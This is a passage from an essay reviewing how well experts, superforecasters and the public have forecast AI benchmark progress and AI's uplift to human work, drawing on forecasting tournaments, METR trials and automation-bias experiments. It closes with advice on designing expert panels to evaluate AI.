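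People outside mathematics were no better at predicting the proof. Mowshowitz notes that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for the 2040s in July and still for 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters on the site do not update their predictions, so the published date was probably later than the one they would have given if asked again. An average forecast can therefore be out of date even when each person's prediction was sensible at the time they made it.

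Mathematicians know better than anyone how hard the Riemann hypothesis is, but they can't infer from that how fast AI will improve. Most of the people quoted here who expected rapid progress worked in AI or were about to. They may have had better information about the pace, but people who join AI companies also have reasons to be optimistic, and it is easy to pick out the successful forecasters afterwards. Most of these predictions were remarks to journalists and didn't include probabilities, so we can't tell from Tao's "2050" whether he thought the chance of a proof in 2026 was one in ten or one in a thousand.

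## What scored forecasts of AI progress show

Since 2021, several organisations have asked people for numerical forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with the results, which nobody can do with a remark like Tao's "2050". The forecasters include AI researchers, biologists, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of them underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems).

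A fair test of a forecaster needs many results, preferably unrelated ones, because one surprising result doesn't show that a forecast was bad. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50%. But if she gives a 10% chance to each of ten events and one happens, her average score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 if she had said 50% every time.

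### Paid forecasters and the MATH benchmark

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of contest problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The best system at the time could solve 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%.

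The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams at school and university level. They predicted 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether systems can recognise images that someone has altered to fool them.

The MATH result partly reflects bad luck, because Google's model Minerva set the record on the day of the deadline. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty the forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

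Steinhardt suspected that typical AI researchers would have done even worse. The forecasters' MATH prediction for 2025 was higher than he himself had expected, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. This evidence is only anecdotal, since no researchers had registered forecasts.

The following year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was close to the middle of his predicted range, and the MMLU result was only a little above the middle. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

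Steinhardt concluded that experts' formal forecasts were better than the casual opinions he had heard the year before. People who volunteer to make forecasts may know more than those who don't, and they probably think harder when someone will check the answer. A specialist's casual remark may therefore be a poor guide to the probability she would give in a formal forecast.

### AI experts and superforecasters

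The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters more directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and included 169 people from the two groups. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Participants forecast dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, as well as nearer-term events, and tried to persuade one another.

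By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results. QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The Olympiad result came in July 2025.

| What happened | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
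| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On these questions, the institute's "domain experts" were experts in AI, not mathematicians judging a system that does mathematics. Knowing about AI seems to have helped, since they gave every result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

Better language models tend to raise all four scores together, so the four results are more like one or two surprises than four. If the results had been unrelated, the AI experts' figures would imply a 0.2% chance of all four, and the superforecasters' a 0.003% chance.

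Some of the AI experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already reached 50.3% around the time those forecasts were due, and many superforecasters had apparently not taken it into account. Their forecasts in the final round were much higher.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was worse than about 97% of participants' scores. However, individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The participants'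 median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so, which suggests that neither was pessimistic about technology in general. The specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the specialists' forecast was 60 times the actual figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times. A group that always expects rapid progress will make more accurate forecasts about AI than about hydrogen.

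### Biologists and the virology test

In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute did ask specialists about AI in their own field. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey on when an AI system would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the median forecast was at least five years too late.

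The mistake affected how the experts saw the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. By their own estimates, an ability they thought was years away would make such an epidemic five times as likely.

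However, the survey took place before the researchers had measured how well teams of virologists did on the test, so respondents had to guess the human score as well as the pace of AI. Anyone who overestimated the virologists would have predicted too late a date even if they understood AI perfectly. A written test also differs from laboratory work, and experts who forecast the results of a laboratory trial expected too much of AI.

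The generalists expected parity on the virology test at about the same time as the biologists did. If knowledge of biology had made people underrate AI, the generalists' forecasts should have been more accurate. The comparison is rough, though, because there were only 22 generalists and they may have relied on biologists' opinions they had read.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected monthly forecasts since mid-2025. Murphy and colleagues chose its 339 experts from people policymakers would likely consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

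In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

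GPT-5.2 got that score by solving five of only 15 problems. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20. A lucky score is more likely when many models take the test and only the best score counts. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the leading models had previously solved one problem each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added less to what AI could do than its score suggested.

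The best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On a set of 15 problems, that would be eight correct answers, which a system with a 14% success rate would get about once in 3,000 attempts. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the score. The experts had underestimated either the systems or how quickly they would improve.

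A LEAP survey that opened on April 20, 2026 asked for forecasts of the 80% time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR measures on software tasks. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

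The experts' forecast for 2026 wasn't especially cautious, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. The two medians may come from different people, so they don't have to agree exactly, but they suggest that many experts expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow down. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

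LEAP's first surveys also asked what the best score on FrontierMath would be by 2030. The median expert predicted 75%, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. Todd reports that the best score was 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's corrections to the test that summer probably account for some of the increase.

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, expected faster progress than most of the other members. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score a year early. He also expected higher revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic than most forecasters did. Superforecasters predicted that the two companies' combined revenue would reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd thinks his own forecast, $225 billion across the leading companies,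 may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

### Forecasting a Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. All three groups gave similar answers (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

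A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems with a team of mathematicians. It later became clear that he meant Navier–Stokes. They also thought that mathematics suited AI because people can check proofs. Experts with low forecasts often argued that known methods can solve contest problems, while the prize problems require new concepts that language models could not produce.

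Other reasons for a low forecast had little to do with AI. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many respondents thought this ruled out 2027 and perhaps 2030. Someone who expected an AI system to write a correct proof by 2027 could therefore still have answered 2% for that year because of the prize rules.

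AI researchers outside the panel were even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts put the even-odds date in the late 2030s, but they answered several months later, after the Olympiad result, and their question also counted substantial help from AI.

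In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035. But the question had only 17 forecasters, and it required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Journals can take years to review a long proof, so some forecasters may have expected the mathematics to be done much sooner.

The exact wording of a forecasting question can keep an important event from counting. In a LEAP survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the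 suspension did not settle the question because Anthropic had already released both models.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Most of the 421 participants read the site's newsletter or followed it on social media. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, though few had more than five years of it. Half held the unusual view that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

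| What they forecast | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
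| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some of the people who gave low forecasts for Cybench said the benchmark was hard, without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others misjudged AI companies' behaviour rather than AI itself, expecting the companies to avoid publishing high computer security scores because the scores would attract attention.

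The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate overall, but it combined two opposite errors. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024 gave a median about 30% below the final result, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it. Both groups gave too much weight to the latest score. Epoch AI adds that its own tests tend to produce lower scores than OpenAI's, so people who started from o3's announced 25% started too high.

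The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey included an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. But even if forecasters had started from the correct total and expected it to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Like the biologists, many of them doubted that AI would soon give meaningful help to people without expert training.

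An earlier set of forecasts on Metaculus had mixed results too. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Across all 69, the forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI research papers. Their economic forecasts were perhaps slightly too high.

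The computing questions are weak evidence about AI, because one of the main measures was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the answers also date from before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. But the results show that people can underestimate what AI systems will score while overestimating other kinds of progress in the same field.

Some well-known forecasters also overestimated progress on benchmarks. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems automating AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events and found that the quantities it forecast were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year's progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, their estimate was closer to 75%.

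In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research, and they calculated that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible.

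Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

### Whether expertise is the cause

The public usually expected even less AI progress than the experts, which counts against the idea that expertise makes people underestimate AI. The public's median forecast was 25 points lower than the experts' on FrontierMath and seven years later on the eight-hour time horizon. The public also expected people to use AI in 10% of American work hours by 2030, compared with the experts' 18%. To check whether careless answers explained the public's low forecasts, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast well in other studies with people who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress.

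The comparison with superforecasters is less clear. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts on the four AI results in the 2022 tournament. In LEAP's early surveys, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed, superforecasters tended to expect less progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

Superforecasters also seem to have changed their minds faster. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The experts had started higher and were still slightly ahead. Nobody can score these answers before 2040, so we don't yet know whether the larger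 change made superforecasters more accurate.

In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. But almost all of them study AI or its effects, so the panel shows very little about specialists such as radiologists or lawyers who know their own field well and AI only slightly. Of the exercises here, only the biosecurity survey tested such specialists, and it had one clear result about AI's performance.

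Technical knowledge of AI is not enough for a good forecast either. The researchers who said 2054 had published at the leading conferences, while the AI Digest participants, many of them early in their careers, came within a point on FrontierMath. The questions were very different, since one year is much easier to forecast than thirty. Still, the AI Digest participants had chosen to spend time on the survey and probably followed benchmark scores closely. Expecting powerful AI soon does not seem to have helped them, since those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

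Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best forecasters of AI capabilities succeeded by taking trend lines seriously even when they implied outcomes that sounded like science fiction. The same people had a worse record on politics and culture, where there were fewer trend lines. This fits the 2022 tournament, in which extrapolating the trend was hard to beat.

Trends are hard to extrapolate when scores are low. Todd says he mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Scores follow this pattern if, for example, the odds of a correct answer double at regular intervals. If a system starts at 2% and its odds double every three months, it will score about 25% after one year and 84% after two.

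| Months from the start | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the odds keep doubling | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| Score if the first six months' gain repeats | 2% | 8% | 13% | 19% | 24% |

Someone who expects the same gain in each later period will predict, after six months, a score of 24% for the end of the second year, but the result will be 84%. A mathematician, an AI researcher or a member of the public could make this mistake. Forecasters can also predict too high a score near the top of the curve, where gains in percentage points get smaller. Some people who overestimated the score on SWE-Bench Verified had expected it to keep climbing steeply to about 90%.

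The choice of questions also makes underestimation look more common. Researchers design new benchmarks to be too hard for current systems, so scores start near zero and have much more room to rise than to fall. AI companies then try to raise those scores because customers and journalists pay attention to them. Forecasters often expected too much change on questions about hydrogen, supercomputers or public opinion, which don't have these features.

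Nearly all of these forecasts also cover the same few years of unusually fast progress in language models. Hundreds of people were wrong about MATH in 2022, but their errors all concern one event. If progress had stalled that year, the same caution would have produced accurate forecasts, and the optimists would have been wrong.

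## Where experts have rated AI too highly

Experts have sometimes predicted far too much uplift, which is the improvement in what people achieve when they have access to an AI system. One group of experts still believed AI had helped them after a trial in which it had slowed them down. Most of the forecasts that turned out too low, including the biosecurity experts' forecast for the virology test, were instead about how well an AI system would do by itself.

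### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers from February to June 2025. The developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they first predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they usually worked with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

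The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The researchers had also described the trial in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. Both groups were even further off than the developers. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the figures work out like this:

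| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The trial was small, so the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would be far from what anyone had predicted.

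The developers were good at predicting how long a task would take. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who finished a task with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it. Some also said that using AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

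The developers were aware of the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and sitting idle.

Suppose an hour-long programming task consists of 30 minutes of writing code and 30 minutes of other work. With AI, the developer writes code for only ten minutes, but spends eight minutes on prompts, three on waiting, and 20 on checking and correcting. The task now takes 71 minutes. If the AI had written all the code and she had needed only five minutes to check it, with the same prompting and waiting, the task would have taken 46 minutes. A developer who notices the 20 minutes of coding she saved, but not the 31 minutes she spent on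 the AI, will think she worked faster.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The projects were large and complicated, the developers already knew them very well, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, its suggestions were unreliable, and the developers were too optimistic about it. They could ignore the AI even when the draw allowed it, and might have done so more often if they had known it was slowing them down. The researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well have saved time even then.

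### What METR measured later

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. AI now shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the newcomers. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could instead have slowed the developers by 9%.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

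Developers may still exaggerate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more versions of the question. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

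Respondents also thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. Most of them were not in the trial and did different work, and they were estimating value while the trial measured speed, so its results don't prove them wrong.

More recent models help more than their predecessors did. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot didn't measure the total uplift. But unless Opus 4.6 slowed people down, Fable 5 made them at least 1.8 times as fast on this task as they would have been alone.

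METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace, which also suggests that AI now helps skilled people a great deal. The estimate is less certain than it sounds, because it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Still, anyone who applies the 19% slowdown to today's AI is probably underrating it.

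### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

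The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show that the models were useless. People who had them did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before they stopped. Pooling all of this evidence, the researchers estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.7, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.6.

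Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts of how many beginners would complete the main tasks.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| *Result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

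The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, and their median forecasts fell between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how much the order of the groups depended on chance, it stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mostly because they expected too much of the beginners. They thought 30% would succeed without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. Their medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, which matches Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the main tasks, though that estimate has a wide range around it. The superforecasters' medians imply that the rate would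 double. On this rough comparison, the virologists judged the AI's contribution at least as well as the superforecasters did.

The trial's designers were also too optimistic. They set the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with language models came to think the models were helping less, while those without came to think the models would have helped them more. Language models may therefore have looked more useful to people who weren't using them than to people who were. Both groups said YouTube had been the most helpful resource.

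The models in this trial are now well out of date, and better ones might help beginners more. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never gave them an image. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts rely heavily on one small trial and could be too low.

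### Professionals who leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected

Experts can also overrate AI by accepting answers they should reject. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers to review a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers randomly varied whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

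Teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates whichever label they saw. But they were less likely to correct a harsh grade when they thought an AI had given it, and this left 22% more of the unfairness in place. The teachers who deferred most to the AI's harsh grades were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology.

Teachers corrected the AI's lenient mistakes but left its harsh ones alone, so a simple belief that AI grades better than people do doesn't explain their behavior. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The title of a news report by Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, indicates that the teachers' stated opinions didn't match what they did, so a survey of those opinions would have been a poor guide to how they would treat the AI's grades.

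Such mistakes matter more in a hospital. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Participants reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient from 1 to 10. In some cases, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.

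The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. For example, if nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average, doing 100% worse means rating both the same, and doing 120% worse means rating emergencies 0.6 points lower. With the AI, participants got some cases wrong that they handled easily without it.

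These figures come from the AI's best and worst predictions, so they don't show how nurses would do on an ordinary shift. If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or worsened it by 108%, nurses would still do better on average with the AI as long as it misled them in fewer than 36% of cases. A hospital might reject it anyway, because the harm from one missed emergency can outweigh the benefit of several better ratings. Nearly all the participants were students, so this is weak evidence about experienced nurses.

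Doctors made a similar mistake in experiments led by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country. They saw how an AI classified each patient's sensitivity to a treatment, and whether the patient recovered. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. They were no better at spotting the AI's errors than members of the public in an earlier study, according to the health news site DHInsights.

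These results are compatible with the radiology experiment, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. A radiologist who moves only a third of the way towards every prediction will gain too little from the good ones and still be misled by the bad ones.

### Predictions from AI's own researchers

AI researchers have a long history of expecting too much. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, 39 years later. In 1965, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the problem of creating artificial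 intelligence would be largely solved "within a generation".

A more recent example is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. In 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. The New York Times reported that in 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

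He was much closer to the truth on that narrower point, since the AI in the radiology experiment read X-rays better than most of the participants. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors, so a machine can read images better than most of them without replacing them.

Simon, Minsky and Hinton were experts in AI, and none of them had practised as a radiologist or a chess master. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence of optimism among people who build AI than of how domain experts judge it.

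### Test scores and effects on work

The forecasts suggest that experts underestimate how well AI will do on defined tests and overestimate how much it will help people at work. In biology, experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they also expected it to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. In software, LEAP's experts underestimated progress on a programming benchmark, while Becker's developers and outside experts expected AI to save time, but it slowed the work down.

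Treating a test score as a measure of usefulness can lead an expert to overrate AI as well as underrate it. METR (2026) had maintainers of software projects review code changes written by AI agents that had all passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so the study doesn't show whether they could have fixed the problems.

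Suppose an expert predicts that an agent will pass the tests on 50% of tasks, and assumes that any code that passes is usable. The agent passes on 60%, but maintainers would accept only half of those changes, so it produces usable code for 30% of tasks. Her prediction was 10 points too low for passing tests and 20 points too high for usable code.

Simon and Newell's chess prediction was about a clearly defined test, and it was about 29 years too early. AI Digest's participants slightly overestimated the score on SWE-Bench Verified. In the other direction, forecasters expected too little revenue for AI companies, which suggests that customers found the products more valuable than expected. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

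The overestimates of uplift may also have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters, on average, overestimated the effects of treatments tested in social science experiments. If people expect too much of most new treatments, they will also expect too much of a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, so part of their error was about people rather than AI.

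Some of these experts may have been wrong mainly about timing. A developer who expected AI to make her faster in early 2025 was mistaken, but the same forecast a year later would probably have been right. Performance on practical work can also rise quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026) and had more than doubled by November.

The evidence that experts overestimate uplift in particular comes from only two trials with forecasts recorded in advance. One had 16 developers, the other had nine successful participants, all beginners, and both used models from 2025. Both also tested AI in difficult conditions, since the developers already knew their code extremely well and the beginners had nobody to teach them. In most of the trials where AI clearly helped, such as the one with kidney specialists, nobody seems to have asked experts to predict the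 results beforehand. If experts would have predicted a smaller gain, those trials would be evidence against the claim that they overestimate uplift.

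## How to run an expert panel that evaluates AI

A computer can check a proof or run code, but it can't reliably mark a legal memo or a treatment plan. That usually takes a panel of experts. The organisers can't stop panellists from trusting their own answers or being put off by an absurd mistake, but they can choose the tasks, hide who produced each answer, and decide in advance how to turn the ratings into a verdict. Good evidence supports some of these steps, and others are mostly common sense.

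### Choosing the tasks

Panellists who pick their own test questions will tend to pick ones that seem revealing, such as a question the last system got embarrassingly wrong. The panel then measures how well the new system handles the previous system's weaknesses. If a system completes 950 of 1,000 ordinary tasks correctly, a panel that tests it on the 50 tasks it fails and 50 others will give it a score of 50%.

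To avoid this, the organisers can list the work that people in the field do and draw a sample from the list. OpenAI did something close to this for office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and matched each one to a government list of what people in that occupation do.

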